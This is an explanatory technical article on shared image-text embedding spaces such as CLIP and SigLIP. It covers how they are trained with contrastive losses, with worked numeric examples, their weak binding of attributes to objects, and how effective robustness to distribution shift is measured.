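# Shared image and text embedding spaces: robustness and compositional generalisation under distribution shift

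## What a shared image and text space is, and what is claimed for it

A shared latent space, or shared embedding space, is a vector space that holds inputs of more than one kind, so that a photograph of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" become nearby points. Software can then search a photo library with a typed phrase, or label a picture by finding the nearest description. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. *FuseLIP* (Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues, 2025) lists image generation and multimodal language models among the things other developers have since built with CLIP's parts.

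Some researchers also claim that a model with a shared image and text space should keep working when its inputs stop resembling its training data, and that it should handle new combinations of familiar concepts. Researchers disagree about whether such a model does either better than a single network trained end to end.

### From a photograph to a label

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, that a neural network computes from an input. Geometrically the list is an arrow from the origin. No single number in it need mean anything that a person could name; the information lies mostly in where the arrow points. Cosine similarity therefore compares two embeddings *u* and *v* by the angle between them:

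cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96. If every embedding has length 1, the denominator is 1 and the cosine similarity equals the dot product.

CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns images into vectors and another, with separate weights, turns text into vectors. The networks interact only through a comparison of their output vectors. OpenAI trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet with a contrastive objective, which makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

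The code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP* works through one photograph from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector. The text encoder turns 100 phrases into vectors, one per category: "a photo of a snake", "a photo of a turtle" and so on. The program scales all these vectors to length 1, takes the dot product of the image vector with each text vector, multiplies by 100, and applies the softmax function, which converts scores into shares that add up to one:

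*p*ᵢ = exp(100 *s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(100 *s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the cosine similarity between the photograph and phrase *i*. Snake gets 65.31%, turtle 12.29%, sweet pepper 3.83%, lizard 1.88% and crocodile 1.75%, so the label is "snake".

Those percentages can make a small difference in similarity look large. The logarithm of 65.31/12.29 is 1.67, and the similarities were multiplied by 100 before being converted to shares, so the snake phrase beat the turtle phrase by only about 0.017 in cosine similarity. The shares also depend on which phrases are on the list. A photograph of a teapot would still get 100 shares adding up to one, even though none of the phrases describes a teapot. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, reports a worse case. When the list of labels included "criminal" and "animal", the model put about 32.3% of images of people aged 20 or under into the derogatory categories.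 Adding the label "child" reduced the rate to about 8.7% without any change to the model.

In this method, called zero-shot classification, the model picks the class description whose text vector is closest to the image's, with no training on that task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes it as creating a classifier from the text of the labels. "Zero" is the number of labelled examples from the task used in training, but the model has very probably seen many snakes among its 400 million captioned training images. On ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, an earlier network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

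### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Vision models have often scored well on a benchmark and then done much worse on other data. OpenAI compared them to a student who passes an exam by studying only past years' questions.

Distribution shift covers several largely unrelated situations. The style can change, as when a model that learned guitars from photographs is shown a pencil sketch of one. (Images that share a style form a domain.) The style can also stay the same while the image is blurred, or grainy from a bad sensor. The background can change too. If every cow in the training set stood on grass, the model may have learned to rely on the grass and so fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Finally, familiar parts can appear in new combinations. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation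 in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has seen cyan cones and green cubes and now has to recognise a cyan cube.

Finally, someone may deliberately try to make the model fail. In *Aligned, yet distinct*, Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark that adds altered copies of correct captions, each with one word replaced, to the pool from which the model must pick a caption for an image. CLIP as released ranked an altered caption first for 23% to 29% of images, depending on the kind of word swapped in.

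A model can do well under one distribution shift and badly under another, so a claim that it "is robust" is not very informative unless it specifies the shift. OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the shortfall between a model's benchmark score and its score on shifted images. The same announcement gives CLIP's accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as 88%, while people get 99.75%. OpenAI attributed this failure to poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover.

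### New combinations, and which attribute goes with which object

Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of concepts that were each seen in training. A picture of a single cyan cube is the simplest case, because the model only has to identify the colour and the shape. For a picture of a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the model must also represent that the red belongs to the cube, which is called binding. A model can be good at handling single objects and still be very poor at binding.

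Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Each test item offered five labels, one of them correct. On the combinations reserved for testing generalisation, CLIP chose correctly 92.39% of the time when the picture held a single object. Its accuracy was 31.40% when the picture held two objects and the wrong labels included swaps, such as "red sphere" and "yellow cube" for a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere.

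CLIP got both the colour and the shape wrong in only 1.51% of its mistakes. It seems to detect that red, yellow, a cube and a sphere are all present, but not which colour belongs to which shape. Three of the five labels contain only words that are true of something in the picture, and a model that guessed among those three would score 33%. This behaviour is usually called "bag of words". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes it as treating objects and attributes as an unordered collection and ignoring the structure.

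The 92.39% also needs a caveat, because the released model may have seen the test combinations before. Lewis and colleagues kept certain combinations, such as green cubes, out of their fine-tuning set, but nobody removed them from the 400 million internet images used to train CLIP. Part of what looks like recombination in a large pretrained model may therefore be memory. When they fine-tuned CLIP on the training combinations, its score on the reserved ones fell to 78.54%, which they suspect was due to overfitting.

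### The case for separate encoders

The alternative design is the monolithic model, a single network that processes image and text together and is trained end to end. It does not compare two separately computed output vectors.

Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, makes the broadest case against monolithic models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V. Luthra grants that these models perform impressively, but holds that they often struggle to support interpretability, compositional generalisation and robustness. Luthra argues for a modular alternative by analogy with the brain, where separate regions of the cortex specialise in faces, motion or colour, and association areas such as the superior temporal sulcus combine sight and sound. Luthra credits this organisation with much of the flexibility of human perception and proposes to copy it. Each kind of input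 gets its own specialist encoder, and a shared latent space takes the place of the association areas. A controller decides which modules to run, and feedback loops let higher-level predictions correct the processing below.

This design is supposed to keep a fault in one module from disabling the others. Engineers could add a module without retraining the whole system, and when one sensor fails, the remaining ones could compensate. The shared space would also allow direct comparisons across the senses, such as matching a sound to a picture, and zero-shot transfer between them.

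Luthra cites CLIP as a precedent for the shared space, but regards CLIP-style alignment as "static" and wants a dynamic workspace in which predictions and evidence keep correcting each other. Evidence about CLIP therefore bears on one component of the proposal. Luthra's experiment does not test the shared space, because it uses a language model that handles only text. The argument from redundancy also fits CLIP badly. When CLIP labels a photograph, the text is a list of candidate answers rather than a second view of the scene, so it cannot make up for a blurred image in the way that hearing makes up for poor sight.

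The biological evidence for the proposal is also mixed. Luthra notes that the senses already influence one another in early sensory areas, and takes this to suggest "an early and recursive multimodal architecture". A dual encoder keeps image and text separate until both networks have finished, so on this point the brain looks more like models that combine the two earlier.

Vo and colleagues suggest a more direct argument, which doesn't depend on neuroscience. A shared space may encourage abstract representations, which rely less on individual words or image patches and so suffer less when those change. This is plausible, because captions seldom mention film grain or the exact shade of the sky, so an image encoder that has to match captions gains little by recording them. But plain CLIP has a shared space and still failed on the altered captions in their test, so any abstraction the shared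 space encouraged was not enough to prevent those errors.

### The case for one network

The contrary view is that separate encoders unavoidably lose information that a network can keep if it sees both inputs at once. Schlarmann and colleagues give the example of asking a model "What color is the headband?" about a picture. A separate image encoder must produce its vector before the question arrives, so the vector has to include the headband's colour along with everything else anyone might ask about. A network that processes the question and the picture together can use the question to find the relevant detail. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that in late-fusion designs, image and text interact only when each is "already heavily processed". Sun et al. (2026), in *Bottleneck Tokens for Unified Multimodal Retrieval*, similarly criticise CLIP because encoding image and text independently prevents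 single words from interacting with single pieces of the image, which limits the model on tasks that depend on fine detail.

*SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes a current model built on this view. It has no pretrained image encoder. Two thin layers cut the picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and each patch becomes one token (a unit of input, like a word). Image and text tokens pass through the same attention mechanism at every layer. A picture 1,024 pixels on a side becomes 1,024 tokens, where CLIP would produce one vector. The paper calls this interface "near-lossless". It still compresses the image somewhat, but the model doesn't have to summarise the whole scene in advance.

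Both sides largely accept that separate encoders are more practical for searching large collections. Someone with a million photographs can compute their vectors once and store them. Each new search then takes one pass through the text encoder and many fast dot products. A network that processes the query and photograph together has to run in full for every pair. For large-scale search, this difference may decide which design is used, whatever the robustness tests show.

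The two designs are also less opposed than the argument suggests. Schlarmann and colleagues' FuseLIP sends image and text tokens through a single encoder and still uses contrastive training to produce a shared space. Using separate encoders and using a shared space are therefore two different choices, which Luthra's proposal combines. *Mono-InternVL-1.5* (2025) uses "monolithic" only for models with no separate image encoder, whereas Luthra applies it to large end-to-end models generally.

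### What a tester has to ask

The claim that a shared space makes a model more robust and more compositional combines several claims, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

1. Is the model robust, and to which shift? A stronger model tends to score higher on everything, so a good result on sketches counts only if it exceeds what the model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

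2. Did the shared space cause the robustness? CLIP differs from an ordinary image classifier in its training data and its objective as well. OpenAI's own conjecture was that CLIP could not "cheat", because it had never trained on the benchmark. Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's image vectors with ImageNet's labels raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10%, and gave no average improvement on seven datasets that measure robustness. If that conjecture is right, some of the credit belongs to zero-shot testing, and a model with no shared space could earn it too.

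3. Does the model recombine concepts? To find out, a tester has to know which combinations were missing from the training data. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, that is hard to establish.

4. Does it bind them? This takes scenes with at least two objects, and wrong answers that reuse the right words.

5. Does it beat a monolithic model of similar size that had the same training data? The answer may differ from task to task. Pearson and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and ViLT, a model that processes image and text jointly, on the same coloured shapes. CLIP was better at recognising unseen combinations in a single object, and ViLT was far better when there were two.

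## Building the shared space

To train a dual encoder, a program encodes a batch of image-text pairs, compares every image with every text, adjusts the networks, and repeats this many thousands of times. The builder mostly has to choose the training pairs, the networks, and which of those networks to keep frozen.

### One training step

Most image-text pairs come from web pages, where images often appear with descriptive text. To collect CLIP's 400 million pairs, OpenAI searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. It took up to 20,000 pairs per query, which kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones. Much raw web text is unsuitable for training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that only 15 million of the 100 million photographs in YFCC100M remained after filtering for English titles and descriptions, because many of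 the "titles" were camera file names.

Almost any network that turns an image into a vector can serve as the image encoder. For CLIP, OpenAI tried ResNets and Vision Transformers. A Vision Transformer splits the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer. Its base version has 63 million parameters and accepts up to 76 tokens.

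The two encoders may produce vectors of different lengths, so each gets a projection, a learned matrix that maps its output into the common space. The smallest model that Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, describe has an image network 768 numbers wide and a text network 1,024 wide, and its shared space has 1,024 dimensions. The program then scales each projected vector to length 1. With *f* and *g* for the encoders and *W* for the projections, image *i* and text *j* become

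*u*ᵢ = *W*ᶠ*f*(*I*ᵢ) / ‖*W*ᶠ*f*(*I*ᵢ)‖  and  *v*ⱼ = *W*ᵍ*g*(*T*ⱼ) / ‖*W*ᵍ*g*(*T*ⱼ)‖

and their similarity is *s*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ. Without the scaling, training could lower the loss just by making vectors longer.

A batch of *N* pairs gives an *N* by *N* table of similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries. The loss function turns the table into one number, and gradient descent adjusts the encoders and projections slightly to lower that number.

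### The softmax loss, worked on three pairs

CLIP's loss treats each row of the table as a multiple-choice question (which caption belongs to this image?) and each column as another (which image belongs to this caption?):

*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ log( exp(*t s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t s*ᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(*t s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t s*ⱼᵢ) ) ]

The scale *t* is the inverse of the temperature τ. Suppose a batch holds three photographs with their captions, and the encoders currently produce these cosine similarities:

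| | "a dog on a beach" | "a bowl of tomato soup" | "a red car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| soup photo | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| car photo | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With *t* set to 10, the scaled scores in the dog photo's row are 5, 2 and 1, and the correct caption gets a softmax share of *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + *e*² + *e*¹), or 94%. The negative logarithm of that share is 0.066. The other two rows give 0.055 and 0.170, for an average of 0.097. The columns average 0.147, which is higher because the soup is also red. This makes "a red car" fairly similar to the soup photo, so the car photo gets only a 71% share in that caption's column. The loss is the mean of the two averages, 0.122. If every pairing had the same score, the loss would be log 3, about 1.10.

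The temperature determines how much a difference in similarity affects the loss. With *t* = 1, the same table gives a loss of 0.89, not much better than guessing, even though every true pair ranks first. With *t* = 100, the loss falls below 0.00001, and nearly all of it comes from the similarity between the soup photo and the caption "a red car". A large *t* therefore concentrates training on the closest wrong answers. OpenAI made the temperature a learned parameter that started at 0.07, equivalent to a *t* of about 14, and capped *t* at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

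Now let the web page have the wrong caption for the car: "a sleeping cat", with a similarity of 0.3 to the dog photo and 0.1 to each of the others. The loss rises to 0.677. How hard training pulls on each similarity follows from the derivative

∂*L*/∂*s*ᵢⱼ = (*t*/2*N*)(*p*ᵢⱼ + *q*ᵢⱼ − 2δᵢⱼ)

where *p* is the softmax share along the row, *q* the share down the column, and δ is 1 for a listed pair and 0 otherwise. For the car photo and its correct caption the derivative is −0.75. For the car photo and the cat caption it is −2.80, so the false pair pulls almost four times as hard as the true one did. The loss has no means of telling a caption that is wrong from one that the model has yet to learn.

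Two captions that fit the same image cause a different problem. Suppose we replace the car pair with a second dog photo captioned "a puppy by the sea", and both dog photos have a similarity of 0.5 with both dog captions. The soup caption scores 0.2 with either dog photo, and the soup photo scores 0.1 with either dog caption. The model has made no mistake, yet the loss is 0.482. As long as the model cannot tell the two dog pairs apart, the loss cannot fall below two thirds of log 2, or 0.462. Training pulls each dog photo towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other dog caption about equally hard, and the net effect favours any feature that separates the two pairs. Such a feature is informative if one animal really is a puppy, but it is noise if the captions just describe the same thing in different words. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image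 Pre-Training*, call the usual assumption that captions of other images are unrelated to a given image "noisy and imperfect".

### The sigmoid loss

SigLIP, the model in that paper, drops the multiple-choice question. Each cell of the table becomes a separate yes-or-no question about whether this image and this text belong together:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( *z*ᵢⱼ(*t s*ᵢⱼ + *b*) ),  where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

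Here *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a listed pair and −1 for every other combination, and *b* is a learned bias. The formula printed in the SigLIP paper reverses the sign of *b*, but the paper's pseudocode is correct, as is the formula in *When Does Sharing Work?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The ratio −*b*/*t* is the similarity at which the answer switches from no to yes. For the batch of three, a bias of −3 puts that threshold at 0.3.

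| Batch | Softmax loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| three correct, distinct pairs | 0.122 | 0.730 |
| car photo captioned "a sleeping cat" | 0.677 | 1.334 |
| second dog pair in place of the car | 0.482 | 1.812 |

The two columns are on different scales, so only changes within a column are meaningful. With the cat caption, the entire rise in the sigmoid loss comes from one cell, the false pair, whose term goes from 0.31 to 2.13. With two dogs in the batch, the two cells wrongly counted as mismatches make up 78% of the total. Captions that fit several images are therefore still a problem with the sigmoid loss, and a bigger one in this small example.

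SigLIP starts with *t* = 10 and a bias of *b* = −10. For a pair with similarity 0, the initial probability of a match is then about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate in a batch of 16,000 to 32,000. Without that starting point, the many mismatches would dominate the first updates. In a short training run, the bias raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 63.0%.

The main practical advantage of the sigmoid loss is that it needs less memory. The softmax needs a sum over a whole row or column before it can score any cell, whereas the sigmoid loss can process the table in blocks and add up the results. On four of Google's TPU chips, Zhai and colleagues could fit a batch of 4,096 with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with the softmax. The sigmoid loss also produced clearly better models at batch sizes below about 16,000, but this advantage shrank as batches grew. When the researchers corrupted the training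 data, for instance by shuffling some of the pairings, the models trained with the sigmoid loss still performed better.

Larger batches stopped helping with both losses sooner than many had expected. Zhai and colleagues tried batches of up to a million pairs and concluded that 32,000 is enough. Bolya and colleagues got better results when they went from 32,000 to 64,000, but they doubled the number of training examples at the same time, so the larger batch may explain only part of the gain.

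### Which encoders to train

CLIP's image and text encoders both started from random weights. This lets each adapt to the other and requires only image-text pairs, but a great many of them. The alternative is to start from a pretrained image encoder. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared three options on 4 billion image-text pairs. Training both encoders from scratch gave 50.6% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Starting from a pretrained image encoder and continuing to train it gave 57.2%. Locking that encoder and training only the text encoder gave 70.1%.

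Surprisingly, the locked model did better despite having less freedom to adapt. Its loss was higher on the training pairs but lower on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. Fine-tuning also made the image encoder's features less useful for simple classifiers. The likely explanation is that the pretrained encoder had learned general features from cleaner data, and training on web captions overwrote some of them. However, part of the damage may have come from the training recipe. In later work on SigLIP, Zhai and colleagues found that fine-tuning the image encoder went much better when they switched off weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights towards zero, for the pretrained part. The comparison with training from scratch is also uneven, because the pretrained encoder had already learned from a large set of other images.

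Locking also saves computation. The image vectors never change, so a builder can compute them once and store them. With a locked image encoder and the sigmoid loss, a model reached just under 80% on ImageNet after one day of training on four TPU chips. But the text encoder can only learn to match text to distinctions the image encoder already makes. Zhai and colleagues saw this when they tried locked encoders that had been trained in different ways. One trained only on ImageNet reached 64.3% on ImageNet, compared with 55.5% for DINO, an encoder trained without labels. But on COCO it found the right caption for 25.4% of images, compared with 33.4% for DINO. The case for locking is weaker for retrieval in general, and the unlocked versions sometimes overtook the locked one with very long training.

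A builder can go further and freeze both encoders. *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) pairs image encoders from the DINOv2 family with language models such as RoBERTa or Llama 3, and trains only light projection layers on top. This suits fields with plenty of images and text but few matched pairs. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) works with only 100 to 500 pairs.

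A small set of pairs may not be enough to determine the map from image vectors to text vectors. Suppose the map is a matrix that takes image vectors of 1,024 numbers to text vectors of 768. Each of the 768 outputs depends on 1,024 unknown weights, but 500 pairs supply only 500 equations for them, so infinitely many maps fit the pairs perfectly and most are useless on other data. Choosing among them requires a further constraint. *SOTAlign* (2026) finds that simple linear methods recover a meaningful alignment from very few pairs, and then improves it using unpaired images and texts. Several such methods assume that separately trained encoders organise concepts similarly, so that images of cats and dogs are close together in one space and the words "cat" and "dog" are close together in the other.

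Without any pairs, a method can rely only on that similarity of arrangement. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026), which attempts this with whole collections of encoders, notes that the search for a linear map can fail even when a suitable one exists. Results also depend on the choice of encoder and on where in the encoder the vectors are read. In *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), pairings that used SigLIP's text encoder put the right item first in 20.5% of searches on the Flickr30k captioned photographs, while other families of text model averaged roughly 28% to 42%. The SigLIP vectors were averages over the encoder's hidden states, not the output that training had aligned with images, and the paper warns against treating the result as a general assessment of SigLIP.

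### Attaching further senses through images

Collecting data in which images, text, sound and depth readings all occur together is hardly feasible. In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for it by pairing each other kind of data with images. They froze the image and text encoders of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and added new encoders for audio, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Each new encoder learned with the softmax loss from natural pairs, such as a video frame and its soundtrack or a photograph and its depth map, without training on text.

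ImageBind can still label sounds from written descriptions. For example, it places the sound of barking in a video near pictures of dogs, which are already near the phrase "a dog barking", so the sound and the phrase end up close together. On ESC, a test with 50 kinds of environmental sound, ImageBind reached 66.9% accuracy, where chance is about 2%. AudioCLIP, which was trained on sounds paired with their category names, reached 68.6%, and the best specialist model reached 97.0%.

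Two senses that each align with images will plausibly align with each other, but the geometry doesn't guarantee it. If a sound and a phrase each have cosine similarity *c* with the same image, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2*c*² − 1. For *c* = 0.9 that is 0.62, which is still close. For *c* = 0.5, the value for the dog pair in the worked batch, it is −0.5. Alignment through images therefore has to be measured for each pair of senses. The quality of the image encoder matters a lot because the other encoders are aligned to it. Replacing a small image encoder with a large one raised accuracy by 7% on depth and 4% on audio, although the depth and audio encoders stayed the same size.

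Settings that work for images and text may not carry over to other modalities such as audio and depth. Girdhar and colleagues found that a fixed temperature worked better than a learned one, but the best value differed between modalities. For audio it was 0.05, and raising it to 1.0, the best value for depth, cut accuracy on ESC from 56.7% to 24.3%. Depth, which had a small dataset, also did best with the smallest batches they tried.

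Aligning modalities two at a time cannot capture some of the relations among them. Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues (2025), in *The More, the Merrier*, give an example built from three bits, in which the third is 1 exactly when the other two differ. Any two of the bits are statistically independent, so a pairwise loss gives the model nothing to learn, yet any two together determine the third. A model trained on all three pairings stayed at chance, about 3%. Koutoupis and colleagues propose adding a small network that fuses two inputs into one vector, and aligning that vector with the third input in addition to aligning the pairs.

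In a 2026 design, Sun and colleagues encode images, video and audio with a single network instead of separate ones. The network starts from SigLIP 2's weights, and text still has its own encoder. Each update sums the gradients from one batch of each type of input, so that no type dominates. They report that joint training tends to improve performance on each type over training on it alone, which is some evidence against the worry that the types would interfere with one another when they share weights.

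### What newer encoders add to the plain loss

The contrastive loss uses only one vector per image, so it does not directly constrain the vectors of individual patches, which a user needs to outline or point to an object. Most additions since 2025 are meant to fix this.

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept SigLIP's architecture and loss and added several training tasks:

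- A temporary text decoder reads the patch vectors and has to write captions, describe given regions, and predict the box around an object that a phrase mentions. This is meant to improve reading of text in images and localisation. The builders discard the decoder after training.
- In the last fifth of training, the image encoder sees a crop of a picture and has to match the vector that a slowly updated copy of itself (the "teacher") computes from the whole picture.
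- In the same phase it has to match the teacher's patch vectors at places where half the patches are hidden.

The extra image tasks use separate altered copies of the images, so that the alterations don't disturb the alignment with text. For a large encoder at the lowest resolution, accuracy at locating the object a phrase describes rose from 67.3% to 86.0% on the RefCOCO validation set. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.5% to 82.5%. Tschannen and colleagues attribute the gain in localisation to the decoder. The smaller gain on ImageNet is harder to attribute to a single cause, because the training data also changed.

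Perception Encoder, from Meta, instead keeps the contrastive loss central and tunes almost everything else. Bolya and colleagues made their changes one at a time on a fixed set of 2.3 billion image-text pairs. They tracked accuracy on ImageNet alone and average accuracy across ImageNet and five test sets of altered or unusual images.

| Change | ImageNet | Six-set average |
|---|---|---|
| batch doubled, with twice as many examples | +0.6 | +1.1 |
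| optimiser that allows a higher learning rate | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| final phase at higher resolution | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| position encoding that extrapolates better | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| attention layer to pool the patches into one vector | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Stronger random cropping, brightness changes and mirroring added another 0.7 points to the average, and 2.4 points on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. Every change in the table improved the average more than ImageNet. One measurement therefore can't establish how robust shared spaces are in general, because two spaces built with the same loss and the same data can differ by several points.

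Bolya and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 22 million videos with machine-written captions, representing each video by the average of eight frame vectors. This also raised average retrieval on still images by 3.6 points. They found that the best features for locating things or answering questions were in the network's middle layers, so they added a further round of training to bring those features to the output.

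*TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a successor to *TIPS* from Google DeepMind, reports that a small model trained to imitate a large one matched patches to words far better than the large one did. On ADE150, where a model must label every region of a scene and is scored out of 100 on the overlap between predicted and true regions, the small model scored 20.8 and its teacher 2.6. Cao and colleagues traced the difference to masking. The large model's training had computed the loss on only the hidden patches, so the vectors of visible patches could hold anything that helped to predict the hidden ones. In a comparable run, computing the loss on all patches raised the large model's score from 3.5 to 17.6. They also train on captions of several lengths, from web text to detailed machine-written descriptions. Because the text loss already keeps training stable, they use a slowly updated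 copy of only the last layers as the teacher, which nearly halves the number of parameters to store.

### What the loss leaves unrewarded

None of these additions changes the basic contrastive task, in which the model only has to tell a caption apart from the others in its batch. Picking one caption from a batch of 32,768 takes at most 15 yes-or-no answers, and the nouns usually provide enough information to answer them. If only one picture in the batch shows a red cube beside a yellow sphere, "cube" and "sphere" are probably enough to find its caption. Knowing which object is red would help only if the batch also contained a caption like "a yellow cube beside a red sphere".

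Such twins are rare. If, say, one caption in a million were the swapped version of this one, about 3% of the batches that contain the original would also contain the twin. In the rest, a text encoder that ignored word order could reach as low a loss as one that represented it perfectly. The model can still learn word order, but doing so seldom lowers the loss.

OpenAI's early experiments fit this account. Its researchers first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. A simpler version that predicted which words occurred, but not their order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. Keeping the unordered text and switching to the contrastive loss made learning a further four times as efficient. This evidence is indirect, because ImageNet's labels are names of things, and a model can name things correctly without keeping track of word order.

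The SigLIP experiments show that the model learns mostly from hard negatives, the mismatched pairs it scores as closest to a match. Zhai and colleagues discarded most of the mismatched pairs in each batch. Quality hardly suffered when they kept only the hardest, but training failed when they kept only the easiest. A builder who wants better binding could therefore add hard negatives to the batches, such as captions with two adjectives swapped. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) tries to get the same benefit without them by extending SigLIP's loss with objectives that deal with separate concepts.

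### Checking the result

Before training, all similarities are roughly equal, so the softmax loss should be close to log *N*, which is 10.4 for a batch of 32,768. A loss that stays there usually means that the data pipeline is pairing images with the wrong captions. Shuffling the captions of a held-out set is also a useful control, because retrieval should then drop to chance.

The standard test of the finished space is retrieval in both directions on pairs the model has not seen. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the right item comes first. Testing only one direction can miss a fault. Suppose the soup caption in the worked batch drifts towards all the images, adding 0.35 to every similarity in its column. Text-to-image retrieval remains perfect because each caption still retrieves its own photo. But the dog and car photos now both retrieve "a bowl of tomato soup", so image-to-text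 retrieval falls to one in three.

The two scores need not be equal in a good model. On COCO, a base-sized CLIP finds the right image for 33.1% of captions and a right caption for 52.4% of images, largely because each image has five captions and any of them counts. It is more useful to compare each score with other models' scores on the same test. Before its video training, Perception Encoder found the right video for 44.3% of texts on the MSR-VTT benchmark, but the right text for only 35.2% of videos. Afterwards the figures were 51.2% and 49.9%, so most of the improvement was in video-to-text search, which testing only text-to-video search would have missed.

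Good retrieval scores don't rule out every fault. Retrieval tests compare images only with texts, so a model can score well even when its image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap). This gap matters when searching a collection that contains both images and texts. Retrieval tests also seldom check binding, which is whether the model matches attributes to the right objects. Training loss is an even poorer guide. In *LiT*, models with locked encoders had a worse training loss but did better on other measures. A builder choosing between versions of a model should compare them on more than one kind of task, and on captions from a different source than the training pairs.

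## Measuring robustness to natural shifts

A natural distribution shift comes from collecting different images, and a synthetic one from altering existing images, for instance by adding noise. Accuracy under a natural shift is a poor measure of robustness, because a better classifier scores higher on almost every test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted images, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point better on the shifted images, but its accuracy falls by 14 points under the shift, while the first model's falls by only 5.

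Researchers still present raw accuracy as robustness. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) describes a method that adjusts CLIP at test time, and its evidence of robustness to natural shifts is that the method beats its strongest rival by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four variants of ImageNet. *AspectCLIP* (2026) reports a similar kind of gain and calls its result on one variant, ImageNet-V2, particularly impressive. But ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, so a gain there is weak evidence of robustness. Either method may have made CLIP more robust, but a classifier that was only slightly more accurate would show the same kind of gain.

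### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the shifted accuracy that a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. The remainder is the model's effective robustness. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a standard test set and a shifted one with the same classes. If the shifted set covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, use only those 200 in the standard test too.
2. Measure both accuracies for many ordinary models. Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness.
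3. Convert each accuracy *a* to its logit, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), plot shifted against standard accuracy, and fit a straight line.
4. Find the shifted accuracy β that the line predicts for the tested model *f*, and subtract it from the accuracy the model actually achieved:

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

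An invented baseline makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose the fitted line is logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − log 3, which means that the shift divides a model's odds of being right by three. The line then gives these predictions:

| Standard accuracy | Odds of being right | Odds after the shift | Predicted shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 33.3% |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
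| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75.0% |

Of the two imaginary models, the one with 80% and 75% has an effective robustness of 17.9 points, and the one with 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of 1.0 points.

The logit scale matters because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the relation between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift curves when plotted in plain percentages. A straight line through the 60% and 75% rows would predict 66.7% accuracy under shift for a model with 90% standard accuracy. The second imaginary model would then seem to have 9.3 points of effective robustness, but nearly all of that would be an artefact of the scale.

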